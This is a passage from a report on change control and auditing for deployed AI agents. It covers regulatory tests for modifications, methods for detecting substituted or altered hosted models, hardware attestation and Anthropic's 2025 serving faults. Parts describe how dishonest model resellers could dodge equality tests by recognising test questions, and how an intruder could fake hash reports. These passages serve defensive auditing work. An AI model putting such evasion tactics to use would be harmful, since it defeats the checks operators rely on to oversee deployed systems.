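The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. On these figures, for every 11 pull requests that once went in without human review, about 99 did by the end. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but was approving roughly twice as many without comment. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

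A traditional change board could not have kept up with the number of pull requests. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44, so a board that spent two minutes on each would have needed nearly 15 hours that month for a team of ten.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. This is some reassurance about quality for companies that rely on automated review. But He and colleagues had no data on incidents or on how easy the code would be to maintain, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on the tools.

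For the refund agent, the high volume of changes would mostly affect the tool code and the loop program, where automated tests work best. The retailer probably edits its system prompt and tool descriptions much less often, so people could still read every change to them carefully. The notes the agent writes to its own memory need a different approach, because nobody proposes those changes in advance.

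Towards the end of the study, the company began automatically approving some pull requests after an AI review. This can still satisfy the second premise if someone with authority approved the rule that allows it. The record then has to include that person's name, the version of the rule, and the model and prompt used for the review. The automated reviewer is now also a configuration item, and a one-line edit to its prompt could change which code reaches customers.

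## When a change needs fresh approval by law or policy

Some approvals come from outside the company, such as a regulator's license for a reactor or clearance for a medical device. Each approval covers one configuration, which the operator may later want to change. Regulators have to define which changes are significant enough to need a new approval, because requiring one for every change would mean a new application just to fix a fault, and never requiring one would soon leave the approval describing a product that no longer exists. Their definitions differ a good deal.

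No regulator licenses refund agents, but three changes to the retailer's agent are useful for comparing the definitions. First, the retailer adds the line about being firm with late returns to the system prompt. Second, it gives the agent a tool that can edit order records, including delivery addresses. Third, it moves the agent to a new snapshot, `provider-model-4`, because the provider is retiring the old one.

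### Changes a nuclear operator can make alone

American nuclear plants work under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59. Its reference point is the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant, analyses possible accidents and shows that the safety systems would cope. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can depart from that description without prior approval unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment first if the change would:

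- cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident that the report analyses, or in its consequences (two criteria);
- cause such an increase in the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety, or in its consequences (two criteria);
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material; or
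- depart from the method of evaluation that the operator used in its safety analyses.

The operator applies these criteria itself, but must record why each change needed no amendment. It sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a summary at least every 24 months, so the commission can discover a bad judgement, but perhaps two years after it was made.

To use this test, the retailer would first need its own safety analysis, listing the ways the agent can fail and how often each happens. Suppose it lists wrongful refusals at 1 per cent, the old prompt's rate in the earlier trial. The new prompt raised the rate to 4 per cent, which is clearly more than a minimal increase. The tool that edits order records could cause a different type of accident by sending a parcel to a stranger's address, so it would need approval however well it did in tests.

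The new snapshot is harder to judge because it could change every failure rate at once. The retailer would have to test it, and small increases are hard to detect. It would need to run about 43,000 requests on each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent.

AI teams could easily overlook the criterion on evaluation methods. Many teams use a second language model to grade test replies. If the retailer replaced that grader with a more lenient one, the agent's score would rise even if the agent stayed the same.

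### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. That is awkward for a manufacturer that expects to retrain its software regularly. The FDA's solution is a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the original application. The Federal Register (2024) lists its three parts:

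1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and
3. an assessment of their impact.

Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without another submission. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025, but manufacturers were using such plans earlier. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that tells medical staff how to move the probe during a heart ultrasound. Its manufacturer, Caption Health, used a change control plan for future changes.

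A similar plan for the refund agent might allow any rewording of the system prompt that keeps the thirty-day limit unchanged, as long as wrongful refusals stay at or below 1 per cent on a fixed set of stored requests. The line about being firm would count as such a rewording but would fail the test. The plan could also cover a move to the provider's next snapshot, since the retailer knows that the current one will eventually be retired. It would cover the new tool only if it described that tool, in which case the reviewer would already have considered the risk of misdirected parcels.

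One objection to approving changes before they are made is that their effects are hard to predict. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote that they knew of no technique for establishing in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. A plan like the FDA's doesn't need such a prediction, because it can fix the test in advance and reject any version that fails. The objection is much stronger for a system that adjusts its weights while in use, because an adjustment may reach the next user before anyone has tested it.

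### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed purposes in fields such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain regulated products. The list covers ranking job applicants but not ordinary refund decisions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, uses a retailer's hiring software as its main example, so we will suppose that the retailer buys a version of its agent that ranks applicants.

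Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote in full, defines a substantial modification as a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

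Article 43(4), as worded in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. The European Commission's guide to product rules suggests that the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. The Act also makes whoever modifies the system its new provider. The retailer could therefore take on the legal duties of the company that sold it the hiring agent if it rewrote the agent's prompt to score applicants differently.

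The original provider then has to supply information and reasonable technical access. Component suppliers have to agree in writing what help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made breaches of either duty punishable by fines. This gives the operator of a high-risk system some leverage over a model provider that would otherwise disclose little about its weights or serving software. But CERRE finds that the Act largely does not specify when companies in the supply chain must tell each other about modifications, so a contract still needs to require notice of a new snapshot.

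How many changes count as substantial depends on how strictly regulators read the definition. The definition applies when compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's explanatory *Recital 128* covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Almost any edit to a language model's instructions may affect its accuracy or bias. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this.

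CERRE suggests that the guidelines should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including fine-tuning, new tools, agent scaffolding and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. It also argues that routine updates should normally fall outside the definition. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input. Such companies would benefit from a narrow definition, although CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. The argument is still reasonable, because a provider might leave a biased ranking in place if fixing it meant months of reassessment.

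The Act also provides for planned changes. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation.

That documentation is close to what configuration management would produce. As enacted in 2024, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to record software versions and relevant changes over the system's life, and to keep the documentation for ten years. The system must also log events automatically, including those that help people identify a substantial modification. Providers and users generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would have been long enough if someone questioned an April decision in June, but if a job applicant complained after seven months, the company might already have lawfully deleted the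 log.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, including hiring. The July amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

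Systems already on the market by the relevant date remain exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that released a hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid the new duties for years by leaving its design alone. The exemption therefore rewards vendors for not improving old systems. Neither the amended article nor the recital explaining it gives an example of a significant change, so the vendor would have to guess whether a new prompt or snapshot qualified.

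### A third of the training compute

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate duties to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind the refund agent. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to Commission guidelines quoted by PYMNTS. The guidelines' main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

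If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, it can use fixed thresholds instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. These are a third of 10^25 operations for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others.

The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so if the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to fine-tune it on more than about 5 trillion to become a provider. A fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens, enough to change a model's tone or its willingness to refuse, would use about 1/500,000 of the threshold compute.

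The threshold also doesn't apply to new versions from the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat the developer's later work as part of the same model's life cycle. A new snapshot therefore doesn't count as a new model, however differently it behaves, but the developer's duties continue throughout the cycle.

### California and the developers' own frameworks

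California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires disclosure but not official approval. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers make the initial judgement about whether a change qualifies.

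Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define this term either.

The large developers had frameworks of this kind before the law required them, and used them to set triggers for retesting models. Early versions relied heavily on "effective compute", or training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a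 fourfold increase, or once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

All three companies have since revised those documents. OpenAI's April 2025 revision included a different kind of trigger, which applies when a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model makes its earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. Major new features could qualify even if the weights stayed the same. This trigger is closer to the nuclear rule because it depends on whether the old analysis still describes the system.

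### The three changes under each test

The table applies the tests as if each covered the retailer's system. For the EU's substantial modification test, the system is the hiring agent, with a prompt that makes it stricter and a tool that can edit applicants' records.

| Test | New line in the system prompt | Tool with write access | New model snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule | Needs approval, because wrongful refusals quadruple | Needs approval, because it allows a new type of accident | Depends on the test results |
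| FDA change control plan | Needs approval, because it fails the plan's test | Needs approval, unless the plan described it | Allowed if the plan covers it and it passes |
| EU substantial modification | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | New assessment likely, unless planned | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected |
| EU compute threshold | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered |
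| SB 53 | Not triggered for the retailer | Not triggered for the retailer | The developer publishes a report if the model is new or substantially modified |
| Early effective-compute triggers | Not triggered | Not triggered | Depends on the increase in compute or the time since the last evaluation |

### Small edits with large effects

A compute threshold is a poor way to decide whether an earlier approval still holds. Editing a prompt uses no training compute, so it can't trigger a compute threshold, whatever its effects. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a few lines of instructions, which would have added nothing to the compute total. Pacchiardi and colleagues class prompts, scaffolding and tool use as techniques that leave the underlying model unmodified, even when they improve its performance. Compute is a more practical way to decide who counts as a model's provider, because a company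 can estimate it before starting work.

A test based on intended purpose also misses many small edits. For example, an agent that becomes firmer with late returns is still handling refunds. But the test does catch an unchanged system being put to a new use, which tests based on compute or version numbers miss. In CERRE's example, the human resources department starts using its hiring software to assess existing employees for promotion, which it could do without editing any files.

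Agents make purpose harder to determine. If a company gives its office assistant access to personnel files, the assistant may begin comparing candidates as part of a broader task, even though nobody chose to deploy it for hiring. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines would also stop a provider from relying on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its marketing promoted high-risk uses, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Neither proposal fully settles who is responsible when an agent takes on hiring tasks on its own.

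Tests that depend on effects can catch small edits, but someone has to measure the effects first. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two ways of doing this for models, and an operator could apply the same methods to two configurations of an agent. Their preferred method scores the old and new versions in several broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + … + |Cₙ − Cₙ′|

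Here C₁ is the old score in one area and C₁′ is the new one. If scores of 60, 70, 50 and 40 become 62, 70, 49 and 40, the distance is 3. This measure suits its intended purpose of deciding when a general-purpose model has become a different one. It would probably miss the line about late returns, which might leave all the broad scores unchanged.

The alternative compares the two versions' answers to each test question and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

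κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the old and new agents each decide 90 per cent of refund requests correctly. By chance they would both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. Their accuracy is the same, but their agreement is only halfway between chance and complete agreement. This method would show the effect of the new line if the test set contained enough late returns. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold for either measure to policymakers.

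Even a good measure can fail if it covers only the part that changed. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The provider recalibrates the risk system under a change plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something different, so the alarm system may miss patients who are getting worse. Patients then face a new risk, even though there may have been no substantial modification of either system under the Act.

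Small changes can also add up. Under the nuclear rule, the safety report counts as including the changes the operator has already evaluated, so the operator compares each new change with the current plant. In principle, a series of minimal increases could therefore produce a large one. CERRE suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies that fine-tune models to keep a running total of their modifications. The retailer could do the same for edits to its prompt. If ten edits each raised wrongful refusals by 0.3 percentage points, no single comparison would look alarming, but the rate would have gone from 1 to 4 per cent. The retailer would have to compare the latest version with the one its board originally approved to notice the rise.

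## Physical audit: does the running system match the record?

The third premise of the argument is that the running system matches the record, and engineers test it with a physical configuration audit. A retailer can't test this premise by comparing its latest prompt with the one its board approved, because both are documents, and what its servers have loaded for customers may match neither.

### How an audit works and why records drift

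The Department of Defense divides an audit into three phases: settling the schedule, agenda, rules of conduct and participants; examining the item; and following up every discrepancy until it is resolved. NASA adds that auditors should have no direct responsibility for the software they examine, and that an audit covers only a sample of the records.

The examiners compare a delivered item with its design documents because support crews will rely on those documents for years, and an error could lead crews to buy the wrong spare parts. The department recommends repeating the audit if production restarts after several years or moves to a new contractor. An AI operator has much the same reason to repeat it after moving a model to a new cloud service or type of chip.

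Even an accurate record tends to stop matching the item once people start maintaining it. The department blames expediency, unauthorised changes, overwork, carelessness, unfinished paperwork and cannibalisation (taking a part from one unit to repair another). Any of these could affect the refund agent. An engineer on night duty might edit the live prompt to stop a run of bad replies, intending to file the change in the morning. Or a manager might approve `refund-prompt-15` and an employee might move the production label without anyone updating the status record.

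Auditors who find a mismatch can correct either the running system or the record. Correcting the record is risky for a prompt, because an edit that nobody reviewed will then look like an approved version. The change board should decide on the edit before an auditor updates the record.

NASA puts the functional audit before the physical one. That order works when the tested unit stays unchanged in a hangar until examiners inspect it. But a hosted model can change between a test on Monday and a customer's message on Tuesday, and test results count only if the tested system is the one in use. For AI systems, the operator therefore has to do the physical audit first and keep repeating it.

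### An operator that holds the weights

Suppose the retailer ran a downloadable model on 50 servers of its own. On each server, an auditor could:

1. hash the weight files as the serving software loads them, and compare the result with the manifest;
2. read the settings in force, including the precision, the chat template and the sampling values;
3. capture the text that the loop program sends to the model, and hash the system prompt and tool descriptions in it; and
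4. compare the tool code, the loop program and the policy index with their entries in the manifest.

The third step has to use the text actually sent to the model, because the prompt file in the repository may be correct while the program sends something else. If xAI had been comparing a hash of the live text with the approved hash in July 2025, the check would have found a mismatch on the first request after an update restored Grok's obsolete instructions.

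Checking every server is better here than sampling, which suits audits done by hand. If one of 50 servers still has last month's prompt, an auditor who picks five at random will miss it nine times out of ten. A program can check each server whenever it starts, and keep customer traffic away from any that fails the check. Hashing 140 gigabytes of weights as part of this check takes minutes.

An intruder with full control of a server could make the program report the approved hashes regardless of what was running. This matters much less for drift caused by haste or carelessness.

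If the model is hosted, the retailer can still audit its own six parts of the refund agent this way, but it has to judge the provider's three parts from the model's replies.

### Resellers and false names

Some sellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found 187 research papers that had used these services. They audited 24 endpoints (addresses where a seller offers a particular model) from three of the services by sending carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with the "fingerprints" of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and three more deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37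 per cent through the resellers.

A fingerprint match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also provide little evidence about official providers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

### Detecting a change

The retailer can check whether a hosted model has changed since April by comparing its current replies with April's replies from the same service. Checking whether it is the model the seller names requires comparing it with a trusted copy, which customers can't get for a closed model.

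The cheapest way to detect a change is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to possible tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers took ten samples from each of the two versions being compared. They averaged each token's values within each version, then calculated the average gap between the versions across tokens. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly shuffled the 20 samples into two random groups and counted how often the gap between the groups was at least as large.

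Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas an older text-based test reliably detected removal only when half the weights were gone. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the older test. They also monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, a rate of about two per endpoint per year.

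The method can't distinguish new weights from a new type of GPU. It also works only if the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, 23 per cent of reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for users with no special access, which uses the first token of a reply.

### Testing whether the named model is the one in use

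A seller could save money by answering one request in ten with a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this that needs only the text of 200 replies and a genuine copy of the advertised model. For each reply, the auditor calculates how improbable it is under the genuine copy:

z = S / √V

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability. S is the total surprisal of the reply's tokens minus the total that the model's own probabilities predict, and V is the variance of that difference. Genuine replies should score around zero, and about one in 740 should score above 3 if the scores follow a normal distribution.

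Honest sellers choose different temperatures, discourage repetition or add their own system prompts, and each choice shifts the scores of the whole batch. Mei and colleagues therefore first find the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, then count the replies that still score above 3. They set the alarm threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The threshold ranged from five to eight such replies out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies, and the alarm required a count above it.

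On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The table shows how often the test detected a seller that sent 10 per cent of requests to a substitute.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
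| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related model, cheaper to run | 89% | 100% |

The test was weakest at detecting the previous release, which is the closest case here to an alias that points to the wrong snapshot. In long replies from the developer's platform, it almost never detected the previous release, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short replies, while an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed most audits. Mei and colleagues simulated dishonest sellers by mixing replies, so nobody yet knows how well the test works against a seller that is trying to avoid detection.

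The older text-based test is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced. They took 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations of each from the service, and as many from a trusted copy. Each continuation ran to at most 50 tokens. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same token, and compared the two sources with the formula

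distance = a + b − 2c

where a is the average similarity between two trusted replies, b is the average between two replies from the service, and c is the average between one of each. If a is 20, b is 24 and c is 15, the distance is 14. If both sources serve the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for quantised or watermarked models, but it did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed. Perplexity's failed every time, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no audited company saw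 the results before publication.

Later work suggests those detection rates were optimistic. When Mei and colleagues calibrated model equality testing to allow for the same range of honest configurations as their own test, it detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions in short replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test flagged a seller who used an 8-bit copy for only 20 per cent of replies about as often as it flagged an honest one. A dishonest seller could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

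Benchmarks were no better at detecting quantised copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 per cent.

The choice of prompt strongly affects how easily a test can detect a substituted model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an experiment with a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model. When the prompt allowed many different answers, 42 per cent of the copy's replies triggered the test, so about 72 requests would expose a seller that used the copy a tenth of the time. The rate fell to 6 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate, when the prompt had more predictable answers.

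An agent's choice of tools may be better evidence than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text tests can wrongly flag an honest provider just because it uses a different system prompt. Its method compares how often models choose each tool in set situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in the paper's evaluation. This would suit the refund agent, since its tool calls are what cost the retailer money.

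The retailer has no trusted copy of `provider-model-3`, so it can't establish that the model was genuine to begin with. It could still save 250 replies on the day its board approves the agent and run an equality test each month comparing new replies with the saved ones. A clear difference would be a good reason to rerun its own evaluations.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gives the customer a signed statement from the chip, so there is no need to infer the model from its replies. Cai and colleagues describe a version that uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects programs and data from outside access or alteration. NVIDIA builds the technology into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A check would go roughly like this:

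1. As the service starts, the system computes hashes of the serving software and the weights.
2. The hardware signs those measurements with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with approved values.

The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so even a developer that keeps its weights private could publish one. But the customer also needs to know what the approved software does, which is why Cai and colleagues want the serving software to be open source.

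The loss of speed seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected service produced 943 tokens per second, compared with 971 without protection. With a single request, the loss was about 15 per cent. They didn't test a large model spread over many chips. They saw adoption as the main obstacle, since a customer can't use attestation unless the provider offers it.

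Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed going further by signing every reply. Each signature would cover the request, the reply, the hash of the weights and the identity of the deployment. The retailer could have stored such a signature with the kettle conversation and used it as evidence to fill in the weights entry of its manifest. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system did this. The proposal was one person's draft for an internet standard, and it expired on 2 October.

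### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

All of these methods look for the wrong model or the wrong software. In 2025, Anthropic's customers got worse replies from the right model.

When users complained about Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote in the comment, which Willison quoted. By August 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each type of chip needed its own optimisations, although the company held them all to what it called "strict equivalence standards".

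Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

From 5 August, the routing system sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so if a customer's first message was misrouted, the next one probably would be too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

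**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some TPU servers. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

To choose a token, the serving software first finds the most probable candidates. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some of the calculations to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the best candidate. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for one form of this problem. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround,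 believing they had fixed the cause.

The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the top candidates. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company reversed the code change and switched to an exact routine, which was slightly less efficient.

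Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident report for customers, credits detailed reports from users with helping the company find the faults.

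Working back from Anthropic's description, the main checks would probably have done as follows.

| Check | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | No, if the other servers held the same weights | No | No |
| Server settings against the baseline | Yes, if the baseline says which servers handle which requests | Yes, unless the baseline contained the same mistake | No |
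| Hardware attestation | Only if it covers the settings and the customer knows what to expect | Same condition | No |
| Statistical test of replies | Unlikely at 0.8%; possible at 16% | Possible | Possible, at the affected batch sizes |
| A test aimed at the fault | Evaluations that use the live routing | A search for unexpected characters | The fast routine against an exact one |

A customer would have had trouble running the statistical tests. Mei and colleagues' test needs the model's weights, and Cai and colleagues found in a March 2025 survey of providers that Anthropic didn't return token probabilities. But the second and third faults didn't affect Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, so a customer could in principle have compared Claude's replies from Anthropic with those from Amazon. This would have required many separate conversations, because sticky routing could send a whole conversation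 to a good server.

Anthropic has since added a search for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. His criticism best fits the compiler fault. A unit test could have compared the fast routine's answers with exact ones at many batch sizes, without relying on anyone to notice that Claude seemed worse.

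Keeping platforms equivalent has become harder since then. Anthropic now also serves Claude on AMD's GPUs, and its co-founder Tom Brown says in a video transcribed by Willison that each kind of chip needs its own software. Problems can also arise outside the model service. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products, while the underlying API was unaffected.

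Of the three faults, the compiler fault poses the biggest problem for the third premise. Anthropic was running the weights and code it intended to run, so an auditor comparing the servers with an accurate record would have found no mismatch. The fault was in how that code behaved on one kind of chip, and only a test of its output could have exposed it.

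## Functional audit: does the system meet its specification?

In a functional configuration audit, examiners compare test evidence with the product's performance specification and certify that the product meets it. The US Department of Energy's *Functional Configuration Audit* also calls for complete operating and support documents. For a large system, the Department of Defense lets examiners audit one functional area at a time and settle the remaining discrepancies at a final review.

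When a product misses its specification, the department requires the contractor to correct it under the existing contract. If the product meets its specification but still disappoints its users, somebody usually has to propose a change to the specification. For example, an agent that correctly applies a badly written returns policy passes its functional audit.

The argument's fourth premise, that tests show the system meets its specification, therefore depends on a testable specification.

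### What could serve as the specification

The best-known candidates for a specification are model specs, which are developers' descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world have begun to publish them with little independent guidance on how to write one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules that customers can't override, defaults that they can change, and rubrics for grey areas, such as a preference for actions that the model can reverse.

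Some of these clauses are easier to verify than others. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is easier to assess whether a model ever generates a certain kind of content than whether it balances two competing principles well. Even then, no number of acceptable replies can prove that the model never generates that content, although a single forbidden reply would disprove it.

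Testers can't verify some clauses from the model's replies. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. An auditor would check that by reading the live system prompt as part of the physical audit. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue, which an auditor could confirm only from its training records and internal decisions.

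The Model Spec would also be an odd standard to audit against. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a strict audit would find failures that OpenAI already expects. It covers the model but leaves out product features such as memory and monitoring. The revision of 29 October 2026 makes auditing harder still. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the style rules have gone. An auditor can test a formatting rule much more easily than good judgement, though the new approach may well give a capable model better guidance.

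### Testing a model against its spec

OpenAI has tried to test its models against its whole Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) divided the version current in March into 225 clauses and used models to help write 596 short test conversations. In one, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. The model complies if it writes only one. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

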